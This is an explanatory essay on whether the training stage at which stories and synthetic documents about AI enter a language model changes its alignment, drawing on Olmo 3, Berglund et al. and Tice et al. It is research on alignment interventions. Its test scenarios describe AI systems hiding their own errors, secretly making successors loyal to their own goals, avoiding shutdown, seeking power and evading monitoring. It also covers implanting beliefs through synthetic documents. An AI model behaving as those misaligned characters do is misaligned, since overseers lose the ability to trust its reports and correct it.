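# Whether the point at which fiction enters a language model's training decides how much it changes the model's behaviour

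## The stages of training, and what placement, transfer and persistence mean

A language model is a program that predicts text. Developers train it in stages, first on trillions of words of general writing and then on much smaller collections that turn it into an assistant, a system that answers questions and follows instructions. The general writing includes fiction about artificial intelligence. Some researchers fear that stories about treacherous machines make a model more likely to behave treacherously. Others have begun to produce stories about trustworthy machines and train models on them, hoping for the opposite effect. Nobody yet knows how much the effect of such stories depends on the stage at which a model is trained on them.

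The *placement* of a set of documents is the stage of training at which developers train a model on them. For example, a laboratory might have a thousand short stories about an AI that keeps a shipping firm's accounts and reports all its mistakes to the owner, even those nobody else would have found. The laboratory could mix the stories into the general writing, months before the model answers anyone's questions. It could also train the model on them just before turning it into an assistant, or train the finished assistant on them. Even though the stories are the same in each case, their placement may affect how often the resulting assistant admits its own mistakes.

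### The stages, as Olmo 3 went through them

Most laboratories publish too little for an outsider to follow the stages of training. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of its models, and the institute released the data, code and intermediate versions for every stage. The details here are for the 7-billion-parameter "Think" model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model.

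**Pretraining** is the first and longest stage. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that came next more probable. This stage uses no reward and no standard for a good answer, so the model learns to predict a lie in a novel in the same way as a fact in an encyclopedia. About three quarters of Olmo 3's pretraining tokens come from web pages, 14 per cent from academic PDFs and 7 per cent from computer code. The institute sorted the web pages into 24 topics, including literature and entertainment, so they presumably include stories about AI.

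**Midtraining** keeps the same prediction task but changes the text and the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers lower the learning rate during pretraining and raise it again for midtraining. Olmo 3's midtraining mixture consists largely of synthetic mathematics, code and question-answer pairs, with some instructions and worked reasoning. About a third of it is still web pages and PDFs, which keep the model from drifting too far from its pretraining data. Ettinger and colleagues also reserve small but valuable sources for this stage because they thought these would be too small to make a difference in pretraining. This is a decision about placement, though they made it for the sake of mathematics and code and weren't considering fiction.

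**Continued pretraining** is any further short run of next-token prediction after midtraining and before the model is trained to be an assistant. It is a convenient stage for training on a particular body of text. In Olmo 3, this stage extends the context length. The model trains on sequences of up to 65,536 tokens, compared with 8,192 in earlier stages, so that it can handle long inputs. The model that comes out of these stages is called the *base model*. Given a question, a base model may answer it or may continue with more questions, because questions also appear in lists.

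Post-training, which turns the base model into an assistant, begins with **supervised fine-tuning**. Each example pairs a prompt with an answer for the model to imitate. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but developers usually score only its predictions of the answer. For Olmo 3, other language models wrote most of the answers, and most of the examples are mathematics or code. Roughly 90,000 of the 2.27 million examples concern safety, and 290 concern Olmo's identity.

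In **preference optimisation**, the model trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, and training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Which answer counts as better depends on the developer. For Olmo 3 Think, the institute took the preferred answer from a large model and the rejected answer from a much smaller one of the same family, so that the two differ mainly in reasoning skill. Other developers choose pairs to teach manners or values, and preference optimisation might change a story's effect quite differently in the two cases.

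In **reinforcement learning**, the model writes several answers to a prompt, each answer receives a score, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. In Olmo 3, a program checks mathematical answers and gives 1 or 0, test cases check code, and another language model scores open-ended chat from 0 to 1. Because this stage supplies no text to imitate, a developer cannot add a story as a document to predict, and could at most reward the model for writing a story or for behaving like its hero.

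| Stage | Amount for Olmo 3 7B Think |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens |
| Long-context extension (the slot for continued pretraining) | 50 billion tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.27 million examples, two passes |
| Preference optimisation | 200,000 prompts, two answers each |
| Reinforcement learning | about 105,000 prompts; answers average over 10,000 tokens |

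*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the post-training of the Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens, less than one per cent of the pretraining total. Post-training is still a substantial intervention, because its tokens directly target the assistant's behaviour and it takes more work than the token count suggests. For the larger, 32-billion-parameter model, Ettinger and colleagues report about 47 days for the base model and 9 for post-training, some of them spent on repeated runs and evaluation.

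### Transfer and persistence

The effect of the stories is the difference in behaviour between the treated model and a control that had the same training except for the stories. Suppose the laboratory tests both models on questions in which the assistant has made an error and can either report it or hide it. A model's *misalignment rate* is the share of questions on which it picks the misaligned action, which here is hiding the error.

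Three invented outcomes show what can happen.

- The treated model can retell the stories. It gives the name of the firm, the missing sum and the ending. As an assistant, though, it hides its errors exactly as often as the control.
- Before post-training the treated model hides errors on 20 per cent of the questions and the control on 40 per cent. After post-training both hide them on 15 per cent.
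- The rates start at the same 20 and 40 per cent, but after post-training the treated model stands at 10 per cent and the control at 15.

*Transfer* is a change in what a model does as an assistant, caused by documents that describe what some character does. *Persistence* is the part of a measured effect that remains after later training. The model that merely retells the plots has learned the stories without transfer. Where the gap opens and then closes, there is transfer but no persistence, and where 5 points remain, there is both. Much confusion comes from treating knowledge of a plot as evidence that the plot has changed the model's behaviour, or a large effect in a base model as evidence about the product that people will use.

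Before post-training there is no assistant to examine, so researchers measure transfer by putting an instruction such as "You are an AI assistant" in front of the question and looking at which action the base model favours. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch for this purpose in *Alignment Pretraining*. They use the term *alignment prior* for the distribution over aligned and misaligned actions that a base model draws on when it has to act as a given character, in this case an AI assistant.

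Persistence always means persistence through a particular period of later training. That period may include every other stage if the stories were in the pretraining data, but it may include only *benign fine-tuning* if they were added to a finished assistant. Benign fine-tuning is further training on harmless material, such as code or mathematics, by someone who doesn't intend to change the model's values.

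### The retained share

A single number for persistence makes comparison easier. Write T for the treated model's misalignment rate and C for the control's, with 0 for the measurement before the later training and 1 for the one after it:

retained share = (T₁ − C₁) / (T₀ − C₀)

With the invented rates above, the model that kept some of its advantage has a retained share of (10 − 15) / (20 − 40) = 0.25, so a quarter of the effect remains. A value of 1 means that later training preserved the whole difference between the treated model and its control, 0 means that it removed the difference, and a negative value means that the difference has reversed direction.

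The retained share is misleading when the starting effect is tiny. Suppose the control model starts at 40 per cent and the treated model at 39, and they finish at 15 and 13. The gap grows from one point to two, so the retained share is 2, as if post-training had doubled the effect of the stories. But on a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone moves the difference between two such rates by about two points in either direction, so these gaps could both be due to chance.

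The retained share can also be misleading when rates are close to zero. Suppose the control and treated models again start at 40 and 20 per cent, but post-training reduces these rates to 3 and 1 per cent. The retained share is 0.1, which suggests that the stories' effect has almost disappeared. But the treated model now hides its errors a third as often as the control, compared with half as often before, so the relative effect has grown. No formula settles which description is right, so anyone who publishes a retained share should also report the four rates.

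The retained share also depends on the starting point, which complicates comparisons between placements. Suppose stories in pretraining produce a gap of 20 points by the end of that stage, midtraining shrinks it to 10, and post-training shrinks it to 5. The retained share is 0.25 if measured from the end of pretraining, but 0.5 if measured from just before post-training. Stories added just before post-training can only be measured from the later point. Comparing their retained share with the 0.5 makes the effect of the early stories look more persistent than it is, because the 0.5 ignores the half of the effect that midtraining had already removed.

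### What else changes when placement changes

Moving a set of stories from one training stage to another usually also changes four other quantities, any of which could produce a difference that looks like an effect of placement.

The plainest difference between the stages is the amount of data, so a laboratory can't keep both the number of stories and their share of the data the same across stages. If the thousand stories run to 1,500 tokens each, they make up about one token in 4 million of Olmo 3's pretraining data and one in 67,000 of its midtraining data. Keeping the share at one per cent would take about 40 million stories in pretraining and fewer than 700,000 in midtraining. Tice and colleagues fixed the share at about one per cent, which came to 5 billion tokens in pretraining and 500 million in midtraining. Their synthetic documents included science fiction, research papers, news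 articles, lecture transcripts and other forms.

The learning rate can rise again late in training. Olmo 3's pretraining ends with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵. Midtraining then starts at about 2 × 10⁻⁴, seven times as high, and the rate falls to zero by the end of that stage. Stories in the first batches of midtraining can therefore change the parameters much more than stories in the last batches of pretraining, which come just before them. Early pretraining and early midtraining have similar learning rates, although they are trillions of tokens apart. So stories placed late in training can change the parameters a lot or hardly at all, depending on where in the stage they fall.

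Placement also determines how much training follows the stories. Stories placed halfway through pretraining are followed by about 3 trillion tokens of other text and then all the remaining stages, whereas stories placed at the end of the long-context extension are followed only by post-training. An ordinary training run therefore cannot separate the effect of the stage from the effect of the amount of later training. To separate them, an experimenter would have to add unrelated text after the late stories.

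Text format is the least visible of the four. In pretraining, stories appear as plain prose. An assistant works in a chat format, in which special markers show where the user's turn ends and its own begins. Ettinger and colleagues put conversations into midtraining but separated the turns with blank lines and left the markers for supervised fine-tuning, because models trained on the markers earlier began to produce them in their output. A developer who wants to add stories to a finished assistant has to choose between plain prose, which is unlike everything the model has recently trained on, and a chat in which a user asks for a story and the assistant tells it. The chat version makes the assistant the narrator, which may matter more than the stage at which the story is added.

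### Where the worry came from

Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who writes online as TurnTrout, gave the worry its current name on 2 March 2025. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025), he argued that text about dangerous AI may help to produce it. For example, training a powerful model to predict a blog post whose writer expects powerful models to have bad goals may make that model more likely to adopt bad goals. The same material might also make it better at getting round security and monitoring. The hypothesis covers essays and forum threads as much as novels. Turner proposed measuring existing models first, then running small comparisons of remedies if the measurements supported the hypothesis, and only then asking a large laboratory to try the remedies at scale. In the Transformer article *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*,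 he said self-fulfilling misalignment was still "pretty hypothetical".

The question of placement came up in the comments on the Alignment Forum's copy of the essay, *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*. A reader suggested fine-tuning a small model on gloomy documents, including short stories about misaligned AI, to see whether it became more misaligned. Someone replied that quite similar evidence already existed, and that the more interesting experiment would be "randomly sprinkling doom text into pretraining data mixtures" to see whether the effects stayed strong.

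## How a story about a character could change what an assistant does

Both experiments proposed in that comment thread assume that a model trained on text about AI characters will start to behave like those characters. The usual argument for this has three premises.

1. By learning to predict text about AI characters, a model learns what such characters do.
2. Someone later tells the model that it is an AI.
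3. The model then predicts the same conduct of itself, and because it works by producing the text it predicts, it behaves that way.

Tice and colleagues made roughly this argument in the online post announcing an earlier version of their paper. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* puts it in terms of what an AI agent comes to expect of AIs. Like Turner's hypothesis, the argument applies to essays as well as novels, and most of the evidence for its premises comes from documents that are neither essays nor novels.

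### Learning what a character does

The first premise relies on *out-of-context learning*, in which a model learns something from its training documents and uses it when the prompt doesn't contain it. If a model answers in German because the prompt contains the instruction "Answer in German", that is in-context learning, which is much easier.

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model would behave like a chatbot it had only read descriptions of. They invented seven chatbots, each with one habit. Pangolin answers in German, Aardvark gives a country's international calling code, and Albatross answers incorrectly. They fine-tuned GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, on descriptions of these habits but no examples of the chatbots' replies. Then they gave the model a chatbot's name and a question, and checked whether it answered as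 that chatbot would. Asked about the weather as Pangolin, it should reply in German, although the prompt is in English and doesn't mention German.

At first this failed. Each description was one sentence, repeated in 300 identical copies, and the model scored at most 6 per cent, up from 2 per cent before fine-tuning. Berglund and colleagues attributed the difference to noise. They then used ChatGPT to rephrase each description in 300 ways ("Want German? Talk to Pangolin"), and accuracy reached 17 per cent. Training on worked examples of other chatbots, without the rephrasings, left the score at the baseline. The gain from varied wording is some encouragement for anyone who wants to teach a habit through thousands of different stories.

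The models found it much easier to remember the descriptions than to act on them. Even the smallest models learned to state a chatbot's task about as well as the test allowed, but they were worse at performing it. Similarly, a model can know a story's plot without transferring what the character does to its own behaviour.

One objection to the first premise is that the model may learn the right fact in a form that the later prompt doesn't retrieve. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the sentence "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014" and found that it didn't produce the name when prompted with the office. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) also reports that word order in a training sentence strongly affected what models could later do with it. A story usually introduces a character by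 name and then shows what the character does. An assistant's prompt starts with the category "AI" instead, so it may not call up what the model learned about a particular robot named Ada.

Genre poses a similar problem. To predict text well, a model has to learn that people talk to wolves in fairy tales but not in court transcripts. It could similarly learn that AIs are loyal in novels without applying that to AIs in chat windows.

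### Being told that it is an AI

Knowing about a character is different from knowing that you are that character. Berglund and colleagues illustrate this with an amnesiac Brad Pitt who reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take medicine every day. He won't look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he may be Brad Pitt. A developer supplies part of the missing knowledge to an assistant by writing "You are an AI assistant" in the prompt, but the model still has to connect "AI assistant" to the characters in its training documents.

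A second version of the chatbot experiment required a connection of this kind. The prompt no longer contained the name Pangolin and referred only to the assistant made by Latent, an invented company. Some training documents linked Latent to Pangolin and others linked Pangolin to German, but no document linked all three. The best model scored only 9 per cent overall, although GPT-3 answered in German most of the time with one wording of the prompt.

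There is also evidence that a model can adopt an identity that nobody assigned to it. In an interview with Qureshi (2026) for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, the researcher Owain Evans, who also worked on the chatbot experiment, discussed a model trained on Adolf Hitler's harmless preferences, such as his favourite soup or composer. After training, the model began to identify as Hitler. This supports the second premise, but the training data were a list of preferences, so it does not show that a story would have the same effect.

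The main difficulty with this premise is that "AI" covers many different characters. A reader of Tice and colleagues' post noted that recent training data also contain material from real assistants, including Claude 3 Opus, and thought developers should use it. For an assistant that has to predict its own behaviour, records of similar assistants would be a better guide than the ship's computer in a novel. The more such records there are, the less influence any given set of stories is likely to have.

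### Acting on the prediction

The third premise is nearly true by definition for a base model, because the model draws its answers from its predictions. If it predicts that an AI would hide an error, it will tend to write an answer that hides the error. Post-training complicates this by making whatever the developer rewards more likely, whether or not the model would have predicted it.

Even so, documents can influence what a model learns in a later stage of training. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, one on the full set of chatbot descriptions and the other on the same set without Pangolin. They then trained both by reinforcement learning to write film reviews. A review earned up to 1 point for positive sentiment and 10 more if it was in German. Nothing in the prompt hinted at German. The copy trained without the Pangolin documents never learned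 to earn the bonus, and its reward levelled off at 0.94. After 500 training steps, the copy trained with them wrote 88 per cent of its answers in German and had an average reward of 9.16.

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes tries, and here the descriptions made the model likely enough to try answering in German, which it would otherwise have been very unlikely to do. Afterwards it tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a chatbot other than the one described. A story about an AI that conceals its errors might similarly lead a model to try concealment early in post-training. Nobody has shown this for a story, and the experiment used a reward that was almost ten times larger for the described behaviour than for anything else.

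Another reader of Tice and colleagues' post accepted that documents can shift a model's habits but denied that this affects the main danger. On this view, an AI with coherent goals will seek power whatever its training data contain about AIs, because power helps with almost any goal. If that is right, trustworthy characters in fiction could remove early signs of misalignment but leave serious misalignment in place. The argument for transfer does not rebut this objection, because it covers only what a model expects an AI to do and not what an AI would gain by doing otherwise.

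### Five thousand novels and a being called XXF

The chatbot descriptions were single sentences, but Hyperstition AI, a project led by Aaron Silverbook, set out to try actual fiction. A "hyperstition" is an idea that helps make itself true by spreading. Silverbook explains in *Silicon Morality Plays* that the project first generated about 5,000 novel-length works that retell existing plots and add a loyal AI companion. In one, Huckleberry Finn travels with an AI that stays helpful to the end.

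Silverbook borrowed plots because language models were bad at building their own, often losing track of the threads a story had opened and failing to end it at the right point. For about 2,000 of the novels, he had chatbots summarise popular public-domain fiction beat by beat. For the other 3,000, he took outlines from WikiPlots, a collection of plot summaries. He also gave each novel three randomly chosen storytelling conventions for variety.

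The second corpus followed a proposal by Alex Turner and a collaborator. If the word "AI" is already associated with decades of stories about treacherous machines, a developer could instead write stories about a benevolent being with a new name, and then tell the model that it is that being. Hyperstition generated about 40,000 such stories, each roughly ten thousand words long, in which the being follows principles from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. The name had to be free of associations, so the first candidate, a geometric symbol, was dropped after a reader pointed out that an online subculture already used it heavily. The stories used the string "XXF" instead, which Geodesic Research, the group behind Tice and colleagues' paper, planned to replace with a token that had never appeared in the model's pretraining data. Silverbook wrote beforehand that he didn't really expect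 the method to work, but that it was cheap enough to try.

### How the stories did

Tice and colleagues added each corpus to the midtraining of one of their models and compared the results with those of their own synthetic documents, which they had written around the scenarios in their test questions. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. The documents are short and mostly describe what the AI does and why it rejects the alternative, so "dense documents" is a fair name for them. The comparison is therefore between long stories on general themes and short documents, some of them also fiction, on the themes of the test.

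| Corpus added at midtraining | Number of texts | Tokens | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novels with a loyal AI companion | 5,219 | 881 million | about 169,000 |
| Stories about the placeholder being | 28,872 | 346 million | about 12,000 |
| Dense documents | about 680,000 | about 500 million | about 740 |

The number and average length of the dense documents are estimates based on the size of the whole collection, which contains 14.9 million documents and about 11 billion tokens.

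The dense documents did much better than either kind of story. With filtered training data and the same placement, they reduced the misalignment rate to about 2 per cent on the questions that had inspired them. Tice and colleagues call the stories' outcome a negative result. The one positive sign was that, when told it was the placeholder being, the model picked the misaligned action less often than the unfiltered baseline, a model with ordinary training data and no synthetic documents.

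That comparison is biased in favour of the stories. Tice and colleagues had removed most discussion of AI from the training data of all the models in this experiment. This filtering alone, with no stories added, lowered the misalignment rate from 45 to 31 per cent on the same questions. A model trained on the stories could therefore score 40 per cent, which is better than the unfiltered baseline but worse than filtering alone. The prompts also differed, since one model had to answer as an unfamiliar being and the other as an AI. A fair test would use both prompts to put the same questions to a filtered model that had not seen the stories. Until someone runs that test, the improvement is weak evidence that the stories taught the model anything about the being's conduct.

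Both corpora were added only at midtraining, so the stories' failure does not yet show whether placement matters. They might have done better in pretraining or just before post-training, or equally badly at every stage. The comparison was also between base models, so it does not show how much of a story's effect would persist in a finished assistant.

### Why the dense documents did better

The novels contained more tokens than the dense documents but did worse, so the amount of text can't explain the difference. Tice and colleagues suggest three other explanations: little of the stories' text is about how the character behaves, the stories are unlike the test questions, and the models may have been too small to generalise from them.

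Most of the text in a novel is not about any one character. The companion in Huckleberry Finn appears alongside Huck, Jim, the river and the plot, and most of the predictions a model makes while training on the book are about them. In the comments on the post, one author estimated that the stories about the placeholder contained "maybe 1/20th" of the direct descriptions of conduct found in the dense documents. On that estimate, the 346 million tokens of stories contain about as much direct description of conduct as 17 million tokens of dense documents.

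Length may be a further disadvantage for the novels. The model processed at most 16,384 tokens at a time during midtraining, so an average novel had to be cut into more than ten pieces. A piece from the middle may show the companion keeping a promise but not the chapter where it made that promise. Most of the shorter stories would have fitted whole.

*Believe It or Not* (2025), a study of how to implant false facts in a model by fine-tuning it on synthetic documents, offers some independent support for the explanation from density. The study started with documents that were vague, inconsistent and full of unfilled placeholders such as "[Name Here]", then had a language model revise them in different ways. Stating the intended facts more directly and consistently made the documents substantially more effective, while making them more realistic helped much less. If the same holds for conduct,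 the qualities that make a story readable, such as indirection and a believable setting, contribute little to training. However, the study tested whether a model believed facts, which is different from whether it acts like a character.

Silverbook drew a similar conclusion from the placeholder experiment. He became more pessimistic about fiction as an efficient way to give a model a character, and he thought that dense, direct and repetitive statements about the being's goodness worked better. He proposed trying something closer to a toddler's cartoon next. His view is compatible with the chatbot experiment, in which 300 identical sentences taught the model nothing useful, because the rephrased descriptions in that experiment also made the same point 300 times, but in different words. The dense documents were repetitive too, with about 2,800 aligned documents in the full collection for each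 test question.

Density is probably not the whole explanation. Tice and colleagues found that their models typically reached their final misalignment rates early in midtraining. They first measured the rates after about 8.4 billion tokens, when a model given the dense documents had trained on roughly 84 million tokens of them. If so little text produces most of the effect, diluting the stories twentyfold should weaken them without eliminating their effect. But the estimate of one twentieth was an informal remark, and the calculation would change if the true figure were one hundredth.

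Similarity to the test questions is at least as good an explanation. A reader of the post suspected that it accounted for much of the dense documents' advantage. Tice and colleagues had held back 1,503 questions, drawn from a textbook, for which they wrote no documents. The dense documents worked on these as well, so the model wasn't merely memorising answers. But the held-back questions also concern AIs in high-stakes situations, and the same language model wrote both sets, so the result shows only that the effect extends to new scenarios of a familiar kind. A story about a loyal companion on a raft has much less in common with a question about an AI designing its successor.

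Results from a personality test also support this. The dense documents hardly changed the models' scores on broad traits such as agreeableness and conscientiousness, and Tice and colleagues concluded that such documents may have a fairly narrow effect. Perhaps every set of documents mainly changes behaviour in situations like those it contains. If so, the stories could have had an effect that the test could not detect. Questions about everyday loyalty, such as whether to keep a friend's secret when a stranger offers money for it, would have been more likely to detect it.

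Model size alone can't explain the difference, since the dense documents worked in models of the same size, but size and distance together might. Berglund and colleagues found that larger models were better at acting on descriptions, so a larger model might generalise from a raft to a laboratory. If so, the negative result is a poor guide to the models companies now sell, which have far more than 6.9 billion parameters.

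Fairly inexpensive experiments could distinguish between these explanations. Cutting the stories down to the scenes in which the being acts would raise their density without changing the subject. Padding the dense documents with scenery and minor characters would lower theirs. Tice and colleagues suggest using the same scenarios as the dense documents to write documents about the placeholder being, so that only the character's name differs.

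### Whether a capable model would discount the stories

*Alignment pretraining could backfire*, a LessWrong post of June 2026, argues that the method may work on moderately capable models but fail on better ones. The author labels the argument speculative. Language models are good at inferring where a text came from, so a capable model might notice that thousands of stories about good AIs read like another model's output and that no other document mentions them. It would then treat the stories as fabricated and learn less from them. The author also suggests a worse outcome, in which the model comes to mistrust its developers deeply. Fiction has many children who rebel after discovering that their parents raised them on a false picture of the world, and a model that recognised its own situation in theirs might take on the rebel's personality.

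The author's evidence for discounting comes from Krasheninnikov and colleagues, who fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions about famous people whose names they had replaced with random strings. Other sentences in the training data matched strings to people. Each began with one of two tags, one used only for true statements and the other only for false ones. The model then trained on new statements with the same tags, but no questions to check them against, and made more use of those with the reliable tag. So a model can learn which sources are reliable and then learn less from the others.

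This supports the worry less than it first appears to. The unreliable tag lost its influence because the training data contradicted the statements under it every time. A story isn't contradicted in this way just because a model wrote it. On one of the tests, the model also did better with statements under a brand-new tag than with those under the reliable one, so an unknown source wasn't penalised there. Krasheninnikov and colleagues couldn't explain this result.

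One reply to the post made a similar point with newer evidence from *Believe It or Not*, which tested synthetic documents that cited well-known institutions, believable invented ones or none. The choice had little effect on how much the model learned. The commenter also saw no empirical support for the rebellious personality, and argued that a model without good examples would be more likely to resent its post-training than one that had started with them. The commenter added that developers needn't deceive the model anyway, since they could tell it that the stories are synthetic and what they are for.

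The author agreed that labelling the stories would take little effort and be worthwhile, but maintained the other objections. Tice and colleagues used about 11 billion tokens of synthetic documents, against some 20 million in *Believe It or Not*, and a model may treat the larger amount differently. *Believe It or Not* also found, as the author pointed out, that implanted beliefs are brittle when they contradict basic knowledge of the world. That is a fair point about a fake news report, but it has less force against a novel, which is not presented as true. A model can recognise *Huckleberry Finn* as invented and still learn how Huck talks, and the argument for transfer requires only that the model predict a character's conduct, not that it believe the events took place. But the more clearly a developer marks the stories as fiction, the more easily the model can confine what it learns from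 them to fiction.

A second commenter argued that a model could discount the stories during training only if it already knew it was a model in training, which the commenter didn't expect during pretraining or midtraining. To discount them afterwards, the model would have to recall them in detail and distinguish them from all the other synthetic text it had seen. By then, any stories that had given post-training a good starting point would already have had their effect. If this is right, a model is less likely to detect early stories than stories added once it is a finished assistant. The author replied that a base model might still represent real and synthetic documents differently, and that the personality formed in post-training could use that difference when reasoning about how it was made. Neither had an experiment to cite.

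## The same documents inserted at three points before post-training

Tice and colleagues tried the two story corpora only at midtraining, but they inserted their dense documents at three different points. They gave every model the same post-training and asked each the same questions before and after post-training. No model was trained on the fictional part of these documents alone, so the results apply to the mixture of genres and only indirectly to stories.

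### The models and the test

The 6.9-billion-parameter models all trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. One billion of the midtraining tokens were multiple-choice questions, which taught the models the format of the test. The control is the unfiltered baseline, which had the same training without the synthetic documents.

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the 4,174 test questions from blog posts, podcast transcripts and a textbook on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. The misaligned action would help an AI achieve almost any goal, for example by gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents match the 2,671 questions that came from articles and podcasts, but not the held-back textbook questions. Tice and colleagues asked every question in eight forms, using four layouts and both answer orders, because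 small models tend to favour the first answer.

Post-training followed Olmo 3's recipe but left out reinforcement learning. It consisted of supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations (two passes, about 4 billion tokens) and preference optimisation on about 260,000 pairs of answers.

The three placements also differed in the amount and concentration of synthetic text:

| Placement | Synthetic tokens | Share of the text at that stage |
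|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 5 billion in pretraining, 500 million in midtraining | about 1 per cent |
| Midtraining only | 500 million | about 1 per cent |
| Continued pretraining | 500 million | 50 per cent |

The other half of the continued-pretraining text was replayed from midtraining. Developers replay old text so that a model doesn't forget what it learned from it.

The "throughout" model was trained on all the documents used for the midtraining-only model, plus ten times as many tokens of them earlier in training. No model was trained on the documents only in pretraining, so the experiment can't show what early documents do by themselves.

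For each placement, Tice and colleagues trained one model on documents about aligned AIs and another on documents about misaligned AIs.

### What post-training did to the rates

These are the misalignment rates on the article questions, in per cent. The assistants received only instructions on how to answer, with no description of who they were.

| Documents | Placement | Before post-training | After post-training |
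|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | | 44.7 | 34.9 |
| Aligned | Throughout | 9.2 | 13.2 |
| Aligned | Midtraining only | 6.0 | 24.2 |
| Aligned | Continued pretraining | 0.9 | 15.2 |
| Misaligned | Throughout | 50.8 | 26.9 |
| Misaligned | Midtraining only | 67.2 | 44.6 |
| Misaligned | Continued pretraining | 73.5 | 45.7 |

In the base models, the documents had a larger effect when they were inserted later. Aligned documents lowered the misalignment rate by 35.5 points when inserted throughout training, 38.7 in midtraining and 43.8 in continued pretraining. Misaligned documents raised it by 6.1, 22.5 and 28.8 points respectively. The continued-pretraining models changed most, although they were trained on only an eleventh as much synthetic text as the models that received it throughout training.

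This pattern did not hold after post-training, which improved the control by about 10 points but made all three aligned models worse. The throughout model worsened by 4 points, while the midtraining model worsened by 18 and ended up with the highest rate of the three. Tice and colleagues attribute these declines to a mismatch between Olmo 3's safety examples, which mostly concern users who ask for dangerous or toxic material, and the test, which concerns an AI's own deception and pursuit of power. That could explain why post-training didn't reinforce what the documents had taught, but not why the midtraining model worsened over four times as much as the throughout model, since both had the same post-training.

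### The retained shares

Tice and colleagues don't calculate retained shares, but the table gives the rates needed to do so. The steps for aligned documents inserted throughout training are as follows.

- Before post-training, the treated model differs from the control by 9.2 − 44.7 = −35.5 points.
- After post-training, it differs by 13.2 − 34.9 = −21.7 points.
- The retained share is −21.7 / −35.5 = 0.61, so about 61 per cent of the effect remains.

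The same steps for the other two aligned models give:

- midtraining only: (24.2 − 34.9) / (6.0 − 44.7) = −10.7 / −38.7 = 0.28
- continued pretraining: (15.2 − 34.9) / (0.9 − 44.7) = −19.7 / −43.8 = 0.45

And for the misaligned models:

- throughout: (26.9 − 34.9) / (50.8 − 44.7) = −8.0 / 6.1 = −1.3
- midtraining only: (44.6 − 34.9) / (67.2 − 44.7) = 9.7 / 22.5 = 0.43
- continued pretraining: (45.7 − 34.9) / (73.5 − 44.7) = 10.8 / 28.8 = 0.38

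The figures support neither the belief that the effects of early training last longest nor the belief that the last documents have the strongest lasting effect. The 61 per cent fits the first belief, but the throughout model with misaligned documents finished with a *lower* misalignment rate than the control, so none of the original effect lasted. Continued pretraining retained more than midtraining when the documents were aligned, but not when they were misaligned, and with aligned documents it retained less than the throughout placement.

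Some of these differences are less reliable than they look. After post-training, the aligned throughout and continued-pretraining models were almost equally far from the control, at 21.7 and 19.7 points. Their retained shares differ mainly because the continued-pretraining model was further from the control before post-training. For a company choosing between them, the 2-point difference in the finished assistants matters more than the 16-point difference in retained share. The 43 and 38 per cent for misaligned documents are too close to tell apart, given the variation between forms of the same question. The share of −1.3 comes from dividing by a small starting effect, so only its sign means much.

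### Other questions and other prompts

Tice and colleagues also tested the models on the textbook questions, and gave the assistants three further system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation). One introduced the model as an AI assistant, another as a helpful AI assistant, and the third as a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant. These tests help show whether the result depends on one set of questions or one wording of the prompt.

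The prompts affect the retained share because the base models all received the sentence "You are an artificial intelligence (AI)" before each question, while the plain instructions given to the assistants contain nothing like it. Comparing the base models with assistants given the plain instructions therefore mixes the effect of post-training with the effect of dropping that sentence. The "AI assistant" prompt is a closer match, and it gives higher retained shares for aligned documents.

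| Test | Throughout | Midtraining only | Continued pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned documents, article questions, plain instructions | 61% | 28% | 45% |
| Aligned documents, article questions, "AI assistant" | 81% | 54% | 61% |
| Aligned documents, article questions, "helpful, honest, and harmless" | 68% | 51% | 55% |
| Aligned documents, textbook questions, plain instructions | 58% | 22% | 43% |
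| Misaligned documents, article questions, plain instructions | reversed | 43% | 38% |
| Misaligned documents, article questions, "AI assistant" | reversed | 26% | 23% |
| Misaligned documents, textbook questions, plain instructions | no clear effect to retain | 43% | 35% |

The three placements rank in the same order in every row for aligned documents. With misaligned documents throughout training, the base model scored only half a point above the control on the textbook questions, so a retained share would be meaningless. But after post-training, that model scored 10 points below the control.

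The model that saw the documents throughout training does slightly better than the continued-pretraining model. On the article questions, the difference is 2 points with two of the prompts and almost nothing with the other two. On the textbook questions, it is between 1.6 and 3.9 points. This is some evidence that documents spread throughout training help more with unfamiliar situations, though it comes from only one model of each kind.

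Tice and colleagues also inserted the aligned documents at the same three points in models whose training data had most discussion of AI filtered out. With plain instructions, the continued-pretraining model had the lowest misalignment rate on the article questions, at 11.9 per cent, compared with 15.6 per cent for the throughout model and 20.4 per cent for the midtraining model. Under the other three system prompts, the throughout model again did best.

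The finished assistants with aligned documents were compared in 16 ways, using two kinds of training data, two sets of questions and four prompts. The throughout model had the lowest misalignment rate in 14 of the comparisons, and the midtraining-only model had the highest in 15. This shows that the ranking doesn't depend on wording, but with only six models involved, it doesn't show whether the ranking would recur if someone trained the models again. Still, it is hard to claim that persistence simply rises or falls the later the documents are inserted, because the middle placement did worst.

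The personality test gave different results. Post-training removed most of the documents' effect on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, but the model given aligned documents in continued pretraining on unfiltered data still scored close to zero on psychopathy under every prompt.

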